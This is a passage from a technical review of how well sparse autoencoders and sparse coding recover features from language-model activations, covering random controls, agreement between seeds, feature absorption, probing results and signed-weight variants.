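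To check the measures, Deng and colleagues generated 256-dimensional activations from 1,024 random directions, added a little noise, and fitted a dictionary of 2,048 atoms. The weights of active features were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they counted two active features as one fully active feature. On this count, the normalised loss was close to the true value up to about 20, or about 40 active features, and then levelled off. Doubling the dictionary size or changing the noise made little difference.

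They also fitted three kinds of data that were not sparse sums: Gaussian noise, Gaussian noise rescaled so that a few vectors were extremely long, and vectors of random signs. The normalised loss and the average coefficient norm clearly distinguished all three from sparse data. The number of nonzero weights failed to distinguish the data with very long vectors from sparse data, and the final objective value failed to distinguish the Gaussian noise.

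### Results for small language models

Deng and colleagues then applied the method to token embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token before any further computation. They used four small versions of BERT, three TinyStories models (small networks trained on simple children's stories) and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. In every model, the normalised loss was much lower than for a Gaussian and within the range where the measure had been accurate on synthetic data. The loss rose with the number of dimensions, but more slowly. The codes explained over 90 percent of the variance. The dictionaries had eight atoms per dimension, too few to give each token its own atom.

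In a second experiment, they fitted sparse codes to the activations in all layers of the four BERT models, using sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The codes explained at least 98 percent of the variance. Activations were sparsest in the embedding layer, less sparse in the middle layers, and sparser again near the output. One possible reason is that the middle layers compute many properties of the text, while the last layers keep mainly those needed for the prediction.

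This is good evidence that token embeddings are not like Gaussian noise with equal variance in all directions. It is weaker evidence for the sparse-coding model, because embeddings that varied mostly in a few directions could also score lower than such noise. Dividing by the largest weight causes another problem. A code with 50 weights of 1 has an average coefficient norm of 50, but adding one weight of 25 lowers it to 3. A dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan found could therefore make activations look very sparse.

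The models were also small. The measure levels off, so it can't be used to tell 100 active features from 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of about 200 for Gemma-2-2B, obtained from fitted SAEs, is probably outside its range.

### A comparison on larger models

Delisle and Tan tested models with up to 70 billion parameters against a control based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most. Their SAEs had four atoms per dimension and k = 64. One version of the control used the same 64 directions for every activation, and an adaptive version could use different ones for each. They measured only the variance outside the dominant direction. The SAEs outperformed both versions in every model, although they left 12 to 33 percent of this variance unexplained.

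This result is harder to attribute to activations occupying few dimensions, because PCA would benefit from that too. Part of the SAEs' advantage may still come from having more directions available. A stricter test would fit an SAE of the same size to Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations, so that the two datasets have matching variance along any given direction.

### SAEs with random parts

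A control can also randomise parts of the SAE instead of the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. They kept the activations, dictionary size, training procedure and average number of active features the same within each comparison.

The table shows their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with BatchTopK SAEs, 73,728 atoms and an L0 of 160. The sparse-probing scores are accuracies of probes that use a single feature, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

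| Random part | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms, drawn with the covariance of the activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Atoms, drawn evenly from all directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Atoms, kept within a cosine of 0.8 of a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Learned atoms explain much more variance than random ones. Giving the random atoms the same covariance as the activations closes only a third of the gap, so the learned dictionary captures more than the directions of greatest variance. This is consistent with the sparse-coding model, though training would also improve a dictionary for Gaussian data.

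The probing scores are much closer together. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a labelled property by chance. Causal editing can be even less informative. In one run on Llama-3-8B, an SAE with random atoms explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, but scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Most of the trained SAE's causal editing score is therefore not evidence about its features.

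The SAEs whose atoms kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions are a weaker control than they seem, because these atoms could still have learned a great deal about the true features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such atoms almost certainly can't match true features, because a random start in 2,304 dimensions is almost never that close to any given direction. But a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to the start, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the required cosine to 0.95 reduced the variance explained from 0.785 to 0.691.

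They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. The results on real activations support that interpretation and are not evidence against the sparse-coding model.

Their synthetic experiment is evidence against some SAEs because its data fit the model exactly. It used 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a type trained to reconstruct activations from nested parts of the dictionary) each explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much more common than others, the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. For data of this size, the limit for pure noise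 is 97 percent, so explaining 71 percent is no evidence that an SAE has recovered the features.

### Networks with random weights

Another control uses the same kind of SAE and the same text but removes what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained networks with networks at the start of training and with networks whose weights they replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version with random weights kept the trained token embeddings.

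For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from examples of text that activated them. It then used each description to judge which tokens activated the feature. For larger models, the descriptions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, and reconstruction scores were also similar. The researchers also fed a trained network a new random vector for every occurrence of a token. Descriptions were then hardly better than chance, so their accuracy does fall when the input has no structure at all.

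In random networks, most features responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. Features in trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

A random network can have activations that really are sparse. Before the first layer, each activation is the embedding of a single token, so a dictionary with one atom per token fits the activations exactly with k = 1. The SAEs for the largest Pythia model had 262,144 atoms, more than five for every token in its vocabulary. Later computation can preserve this structure. If x = Dz and the network multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is (WD)z, which has the same code z but different feature directions.

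Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can make data easier to code sparsely. They passed word vectors, and Gaussian data with the same mean and variance, through a small random network with a ReLU. For a given level of reconstruction, the codes for both became sparser. The architecture alone may therefore produce some of the difference between later-layer activations and Gaussian noise, which makes the noise too weak a control for those layers.

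These results count against using description scores as evidence that an SAE has found what a network learned. They also show that evidence of sparse activations isn't evidence of learned features, though they don't count against the sparse-coding model itself. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may capture more from trained networks than from random ones, even if the average scores are similar.

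### A random dictionary in a matching task

A test from October 2026 shows a much larger advantage for learned features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAE codes to match different representations of the same item, such as a theorem written in two proof languages. They gave more weight to features active on few items, then compared the codes by cosine similarity.

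The control replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width, 131,072 features. The language model, texts and rarity weighting stayed the same, and a single threshold made the average number of active features nearly equal (123 compared with 128). The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so a perfect score is 1.

| Matching task (Gemma-2-9B) | Raw activations | Random features | SAE features | SAE features without rarity weighting |
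|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.961 | 0.882 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.898 | 0.493 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.661 | 0.095 |
| Russian to English terms | 0.644 | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.252 |

The SAE features did significantly better than the random ones in 16 of 17 comparisons, under a decision rule that Yang and colleagues set before the experiment. Unlike the probing and editing scores, this task clearly distinguishes learned features from random ones. The advantage depends on the rarity weighting, since the unweighted codes (last column) score below the raw activations in every row. This is probably because common features, which nearly all items share, dominate the unweighted codes.

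The two kinds of codes were not perfectly matched. Half of the random codes had 50 or fewer active features, and 11 percent of the random features never activated on the sample used to set the threshold. The SAE has a separate threshold for each feature, which may explain some of its advantage. The random encoder was also untrained, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained encoders to work with random atoms. The result supports using SAEs to find useful features, but it doesn't test whether short codes can reproduce the activations.

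### What sparse codes leave unexplained

No fitted dictionary reproduces real activations exactly, and the remaining error depends on both m and k. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, use a formula that OpenAI researchers originally fitted to one layer of a GPT-4 model:

error = A(k) · m^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and shrinks faster when k is larger. The second term is a floor that depends only on k. Zaher and colleagues studied 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. In most layers, the SAEs had only two dictionary sizes in common, too few to estimate a floor, so they fitted one at only six layers per model. Shi and colleagues point out that such a floor describes a fitted curve and isn't a proven limit for every method.

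Raising k lowers the error more in some models than in others. In the SAEs with 8,192 atoms from *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, increasing k from 32 to 128 lowered the error from 0.39 to 0.30 for the image model DINOv2-base, but only from 0.30 to 0.27 for the text model F2LLM-4B.

Researchers call the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits this error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder, called nonlinear error. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the linear function predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a fixed L0 as dictionaries grew more than tenfold, but it fell as L0 rose.

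Adding either part back to the SAE's reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the unexplained part contains information the network uses.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear error mostly doesn't consist of linear features the SAE has yet to learn, but the split alone can't establish this. Suppose an SAE codes its own features perfectly but lacks atoms for features that carry 20 percent of the variance. If all features are independent and both groups spread evenly over all directions, the best linear prediction of the missing part from the activation x is 0.2x, which explains only 20 percent of it. The other 80 percent would count as nonlinear even though it is an exact sum of feature directions. A second SAE also did only slightly worse when trained on the nonlinear error than on the linear part, leaving 59 percent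 unexplained compared with 54 percent.

The constant error at a fixed L0 is stronger evidence that something other than missing atoms contributes to the error. The encoder seems to contribute little. When Engels and colleagues solved for new codes with the same dictionaries and the same number of active features, the total error fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. A poor dictionary could also explain why better codes helped so little, judging by the synthetic results of Choi and colleagues.

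How an SAE is trained can account for part of its error. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, the error outside that direction fell by 34 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent for the other models they tested. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text had a smaller error on Gemma-2-9B than general-purpose SAEs, and that less of this error was linearly predictable. General-purpose SAEs therefore seem to miss specialised features that a dictionary could represent.

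Larger dictionaries may not capture rare features quickly. For features in mutually orthogonal subspaces, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) derives a loss that weights each feature by its frequency. Extra atoms can then reduce the loss more by describing common features in finer detail than by representing rare ones. Another possibility is that activations contain a dense component, spread over many dimensions, that no short code could reproduce.

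A floor that depends on k could also arise when the sparse-coding model is correct. If an input has 200 active features and the code allows only 60, it must leave some out, and adding atoms for other features doesn't help. Engels and colleagues compared dictionary sizes at an L0 of about 60, well below the estimate of about 200 for Gemma-2-2B. Noise also becomes easier to fit as k rises, so the fall in error with L0 doesn't favour this sparse explanation over a dense component. A floor that nearly disappeared once k reached a particular value far below d would be much better evidence for the sparse explanation.

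## Whether separately fitted dictionaries agree, and what their codes predict

For real activations, there is no true dictionary to check a learned one against, but researchers can fit the same activations several times and compare the results. If the activations determine a single dictionary, as the uniqueness theorems say they do under strict conditions, and the fitting method finds it, independent fits should contain the same atoms. Researchers can also test whether the codes help predict labels that people have given to the inputs.

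### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as an SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 atoms and were trained on the outputs of one block of Pythia-160M for the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order.

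One study paired the features of two separately trained SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by their atoms and once by their encoder rows. It counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

The matches are too close to be due to chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, a random direction's best match among 32,768 others would have a cosine of about 0.15. But a cosine of 0.7 is still a loose standard for a match, because it leaves about half of an atom's squared length outside the direction of its match.

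With seven more seeds, about 35 percent of an average SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Agreement fell with more atoms and higher values of k, and rose with longer training.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A description of it predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other SAE was unrelated. A single SAE therefore misses features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way, but that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list of those the network uses.

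### Stable and unstable features

An average over all features doesn't show whether the same features recur in each run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and k = 64. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. This comparison ignores the encoder, so it is more lenient than the test above.

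The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs. Of all the features, 52 percent reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable.

The unstable features matter less to the network. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the codes. Removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones harmed both much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent of the descriptions of stable features.

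These frequencies fit the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, under which a dictionary with too few atoms recovers the most common features. They also fit a simpler explanation, that rare features get fewer training examples. More data does help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 percent after 5 million tokens to 29 percent after 50 million. But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent when Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens.

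Some of the disagreement may arise because the activations don't determine a unique set of atoms. The unstable atoms filled fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace that best fitted the unstable atoms from one run also fitted those from other runs well. The SAEs therefore seem to find the same subspace in each run but divide it into different atoms.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but a learned version of one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary breaks the conditions for unique codes, and better training might not help. The researchers note that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a language model arises the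 same way.

The type of SAE matters as well, as their results for GPT-2 show.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

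The ReLU SAE was the most stable and had the worst reconstruction. For TopK, agreement fell as k rose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that small language models use about 200 features per token, so raising k from 32 to 80 should bring an SAE closer to the true dictionary. Choosing k for the highest agreement would instead mean lowering it. Either the estimate doesn't apply to GPT-2 or agreement is a poor guide to k.

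### Agreement with sparse coding

Choi and colleagues designed ConSDL to make separate runs agree. It computes codes by sparse coding throughout training. They tested it on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They used three dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 12,288 atoms and L0 values near 32, 64 and 128, with three seeds for each combination. The seed also changed the order of the data.

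They scored agreement between runs the same way they scored recovery on synthetic data, using the cosines of paired atoms for directions and the correlations of their weights for codes. ConSDL scored 0.84 for directions, which is 17.6 percent higher than the average of six kinds of SAE but only 1.9 percent higher than the best SAE on that measure. It scored 0.78 for codes, which is 35.9 percent higher than the average but only 13.3 percent higher than the best SAE on that measure.

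Different SAEs scored highest on direction agreement and code agreement. On CLIP, with 12,288 atoms and an L0 of about 128, the matching-pursuit SAE had a direction agreement of 0.69 but a code agreement of 0.28. Its runs found similar atoms but used them on different inputs. ConSDL scored 0.78 for direction agreement and 0.74 for code agreement in the same test, so its clearest advantage is that separate runs detect more consistent features in the same input.

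Choi and colleagues tried several sparsity penalties for ConSDL and the ReLU SAE. Among those that gave roughly the intended L0, they kept the one with the highest product of direction agreement and the share of usable atoms. This selection favours both methods over the TopK SAEs, for which they set k directly. It could easily matter for a lead of 1.9 percent, though probably less for one of 13.3 percent.

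Duplicate atoms can raise agreement. If two dictionaries each contain ten near-copies of the same direction, all ten pairs match. Without ConSDL's penalty on similar atoms, direction agreement on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but removing the resulting duplicates lowered it.

Plain sparse coding, with neither the penalty nor refitting, had a direction agreement of 0.84 on CLIP but only 0.29 on Pythia-160M, where most of its atoms were never used. Solving for each code separately therefore isn't enough to make runs agree. All four models are small, and Choi and colleagues say they have not shown whether the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

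### Dictionaries of different sizes and from different data

If activations are built from one set of features, a small dictionary and a large one should share many atoms. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 atoms, on 90 million texts.

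An atom counted as persistent if it had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6 percent of the atoms for the Google model and 69.4 percent for the Nvidia model had matches in all five larger SAEs. When atoms were matched by the correlation of their weights instead, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 percent. More common atoms were more likely to persist.

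An atom can change and still meet the threshold. An equal mixture of two orthogonal directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so an atom for pets could count as persistent even if the larger SAE has only an atom for pets and dogs combined. Matching by weights is a better check, because the combined atom would be inactive for cats.

Larger SAEs had about as many common features as the smaller SAEs, plus a longer tail of rare ones, so they did not simply divide every feature into smaller ones. In k-means clustering, which assigns each activation to a single group, the clusters instead kept shrinking as their number grew.

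To compare SAEs across training data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the full collection of datasets and on four parts of it. One part contained the datasets built from Wikipedia, another contained the rest, and the other two came from a random split of the datasets. Between 26 and 59 percent of the atoms matched, depending on the pair of SAEs. At most 15 percent of principal components matched, with a median of 1 percent.

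This is good evidence that SAE atoms depend less on the choice of texts than principal components do. But principal components are a weak control, because when several directions have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate the components freely among them. Some pairs of training sets also overlapped, since the full collection contains all the others. An SAE of the same size trained on an untrained network's activations for the same texts would be a stricter control.

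Some features also matched across the two embedding models. The models' activations have different dimensions, so the comparison used only the weights that features had on the same texts. About 11,000 features, roughly 8 percent of each dictionary, matched between the two largest SAEs with a correlation of at least 0.7. They included features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities. These features must reflect something about the texts that both networks represent, because a peculiarity of one network or one training run would not appear in the other.

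### Feature splitting and absorption

The best-known disagreement between dictionaries of different sizes is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but is inactive on inputs that a narrower feature covers.

Peng and colleagues followed both processes in features for the first letters of a text. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of inputs that activated the best feature for the letter "a" in SAEs for the Google model.

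| Number of atoms | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest SAE had one feature for the whole family. The SAE with 2,048 atoms had this broad feature and separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", each active on 78 to 89 percent of its own inputs. The broad feature was inactive on most of these inputs but still active on "ah" inputs, which did not yet have a separate feature. The largest SAE had separate features for all four beginnings, and its broad feature was again active on nearly the whole family.

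The lost feature was merged into the middle SAE's atom for "ab". With the largest SAE's atoms as stand-ins for the true directions, that atom was about 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. The reconstruction therefore still contained the information that the text began with "a", but no single weight in the code represented it.

Limiting k favors mixed atoms. With separate atoms, a text that begins with "ab" needs two nonzero weights, one for "a" and one for "ab". A mixed atom describes both with one weight and leaves the other free. This would explain why the broad feature no longer disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest ones.

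The table shows that the lost feature returned in the largest SAE, as the researchers had predicted. But k also rose from 32 to 128, and given the result above, the higher k may have contributed more to the return than the extra atoms did.

The same question applies to their wider test on labelled hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. At every level of the hierarchies, the best single feature for a label matched it most accurately, on average, in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms, which were also the only sizes with k = 128. A larger dictionary also has more features to choose from, which tends to raise the best match's score, although the researchers chose each feature on one set of inputs and scored it on another.

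More training data does not seem to reduce absorption. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than the reference SAE trained on 500 million. This makes sense if absorption lowers the training loss, as Dorrell's analysis implies for an L1 penalty, because longer training would then bring the SAE closer to a solution with absorption.

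Some groups of atoms in ConSDL's dictionaries may also result from splitting. On CLIP, a dictionary with 3,072 atoms had one atom for golden retrievers, while a dictionary with 12,288 atoms had six related ones for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Choi and colleagues present this as the discovery of finer concepts, and note that the retriever atom in ReLU and TopK SAEs was almost identical at both sizes.

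The six atoms may instead each mix the general retriever direction with a separate detail. Each has a cosine of about 0.7 with the original atom and about 0.5 with the other five. If the details were orthogonal, the expected cosine between two such mixtures would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Peng and colleagues interpret similar clusters in other SAEs as mixtures. In their own SAEs, the median cosine between atoms for two-letter beginnings with "a" fell from 0.144 with 32,768 atoms to 0.008 with 131,072. The true directions for a retriever's fur and tail could still overlap, in which case the six atoms would be correct.

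### Why agreement is not truth

Two runs can agree because they share an error. For example, if no two directions have equal variance, principal component analysis gives the same directions each time it is run on the same data, whether or not they correspond to features.

SAEs can also agree on a wrong dictionary. In the earlier calculation with two orthogonal features and k = 1, the error was lowest with one atom tilted by 32 degrees, so any run that minimises the error will move away from the correct dictionary. If one run tilts the first atom and another tilts the second, the matching atoms still have a cosine of 0.85 and pass a threshold of 0.7. Similar caution applies to the high stability of ReLU SAEs, because their L1 penalty favours absorption in every run.

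On synthetic data, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between seeds correlated closely with recovery of the true dictionary. Across methods and settings, the correlation was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. But the features in those experiments were independent and had random directions. An SAE that failed usually ended up with nearly random atoms, which differ from run to run. With correlated features and a low k, runs could fail in the same way each time, which would weaken the correlation.

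A control with an untrained network gives some support to seed agreement as a measure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed but automatic descriptions of the features still scored well, so only seed agreement separated the trained network from the random one. Part of the difference may come from dictionary size. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly respond to particular tokens. The dictionary's 16,384 atoms are too few for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each run may cover a different selection.

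Low agreement between SAEs on a real network is just as hard to interpret as high agreement. The network may have no single dictionary, or it may have one that the SAEs failed to find. SAEs can fail this way: on the largest synthetic datasets of Choi and colleagues, TopK SAEs missed a true dictionary that ConSDL found.

### Predicting labels from codes

If codes isolate the properties that a network represents, they should make those properties easier to detect. A code computed from an activation can't contain more information about a label than the activation does, but it may present that information in a form that a simple probe can use, especially when there are few training examples.

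*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on raw activations. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the SAEs were publicly released. The SAE classifiers were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. The raw-activation classifiers included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

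The comparison imitated a user's choice of method. For each task, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data, once with the SAE probes among the options and once without. The SAE probes were selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when an extra option scores best on the validation data by chance.

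SAE probes gave no average gain in three conditions meant to favour them: training sets of as few as two examples, classes as rare as 5 percent, and training sets with up to half of the labels flipped. The best SAE probes came from the SAEs with the highest L0, which fits the evidence that a low L0 harms features. The number of atoms made little difference.

The comparison does not show whether the sparse-coding model or the SAE was at fault. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore also tested sparse coding with a learned dictionary. They trained probes on the whole code for eight text-classification datasets, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 atoms and three seeds. Average test accuracy was 95.79 percent for sparse coding, 94.63 percent for a TopK SAE and 95.62 percent for raw activations.

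Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. The SAE's codes led to about 54 mistakes per thousand texts, and the sparse coding codes led to about 42. This is consistent with sparse coding preserving more useful information than the SAE. Sparse coding led to only about two fewer mistakes per thousand than raw activations, which did better on two datasets.

On Pythia-70M, with 2,048 atoms, sparse coding scored 92.38 percent, while the SAE and the raw activations both scored 92.21. The 0.17-point gap is about the same size as the standard deviation of the raw-activation score across seeds (0.16), so these results hardly separate the methods. Even a reliable gain over raw activations would have more than one explanation. A code with thousands of nonlinear features gives a linear probe more features to use, and a random nonlinear expansion of the activations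 might also raise the score.

ConSDL's probing scores are also close to those of SAEs. Choi and colleagues trained each probe on only one or five features, using the same 113 tasks for both of their language models. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one.

| Method | Pythia-160M, one feature | Pythia-160M, five features | GPT-2 Small, one feature | GPT-2 Small, five features |
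|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

On image classification with CLIP, ConSDL had the best average precision using one feature (0.52, compared with 0.49 for the best SAE), but not using five. On DINOv2 it was slightly behind the best SAE with either number of features. So although ConSDL's dictionaries agreed more between seeds, they did not generally improve prediction.

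Two dictionaries can also be almost equally useful for predicting labels while having very few atoms in common. Ghosh and colleagues found that Gemma SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did about as well in single-feature sparse probing as those trained on 500 million, and sometimes better. Yet only 2 percent of the features in one of the 5-million-token SAEs closely matched the reference. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is the true one.

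### New combinations of features

All of these comparisons except one part of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues used test data much like the training data. Such tests can't show whether a code has separated two features that usually occur together. Suppose that training reviews praising a product nearly always mention fast delivery. A probe for praise will do well on similar test reviews even if it relies on a feature for delivery or the code mixes the two. The mistake appears only in reviews that praise a product but complain about late delivery.

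On synthetic data with small dictionaries, sparse coding clearly beat probes on raw activations in tests on held-out combinations. The 0.17-point margin on Gemma-2-2B neither confirms nor contradicts that result. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts, and they leave building one to future work.

In eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another. They translated some of the texts, altered the spelling of names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes on sparse autoencoder codes often did worse in these tests than logistic regression on the raw activations.

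Some of the SAE probes had learned accidental properties of the training texts. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room" in test texts that were in a different language from the training texts. One probe used eight SAE features, including a feature for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Using only the feature for mentions of living rooms raised the score on the test texts by 0.024, so the SAE contained a suitable feature, but the probe also gave weight to irrelevant ones.

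These tests varied language and wording rather than combining familiar features in new ways, and they used only SAEs. Running sparse coding on the same eight tasks would show whether solving for each code separately helps when the texts change. A direct test of new combinations would need texts labelled for at least two properties, with one pairing of those properties left out of the data used to fit both the dictionary and the probe.

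## Kinds of structure the model describes badly

A fitted dictionary may also give poor results because activations contain structure that a short nonnegative sum describes badly. Improving the fitting method would not solve this problem. Researchers have reported evidence against each of the model's assumptions, although some of it counts only against the fitting methods, not the equation x ≈ Dz.

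### Opposed concepts

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that nonnegative weights require two atoms instead of one for each quantity with opposite poles, such as sentiment, and can split a single coherent direction into two features that are never active together.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) drops the non-negativity constraint. Its SAE keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. On four language models with up to 4 billion parameters, it reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most sparsity levels. One of its features had a positive weight for "man" and a negative weight for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

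They also tested steering, which means changing a network's behaviour by moving its activations along a feature's direction. They tried to make the models refuse harmful requests, as measured by HarmBench, without lowering their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, the HarmBench score rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the two methods were almost equal on HarmBench (70.2 and 69.8), but AbsTopK lowered the MMLU score by only 0.9 points, compared with 3.1 for TopK.

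Some of this advantage may come from size. Nelson and colleagues point out that allowing negative coefficients effectively doubles a dictionary's capacity without adding parameters, so a fair comparison would give the TopK SAE twice as many atoms. In their own experiments, AbsTopK lowered the reconstruction error by about 30 to 40 percent on synthetic data but raised it on language and vision activations. They suspect that differences in training explain the conflict with the earlier results.

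Signed weights also introduce errors. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored unrelated features in opposite directions, and a signed code would treat each such pair as one feature with two poles. Signs also make codes more ambiguous, as in the earlier example of three directions in the plane. Signed weights are a good fix when a concept really has two poles, though the nonnegative model can also describe such a concept with a larger dictionary and the same k.

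### Circles and other curves

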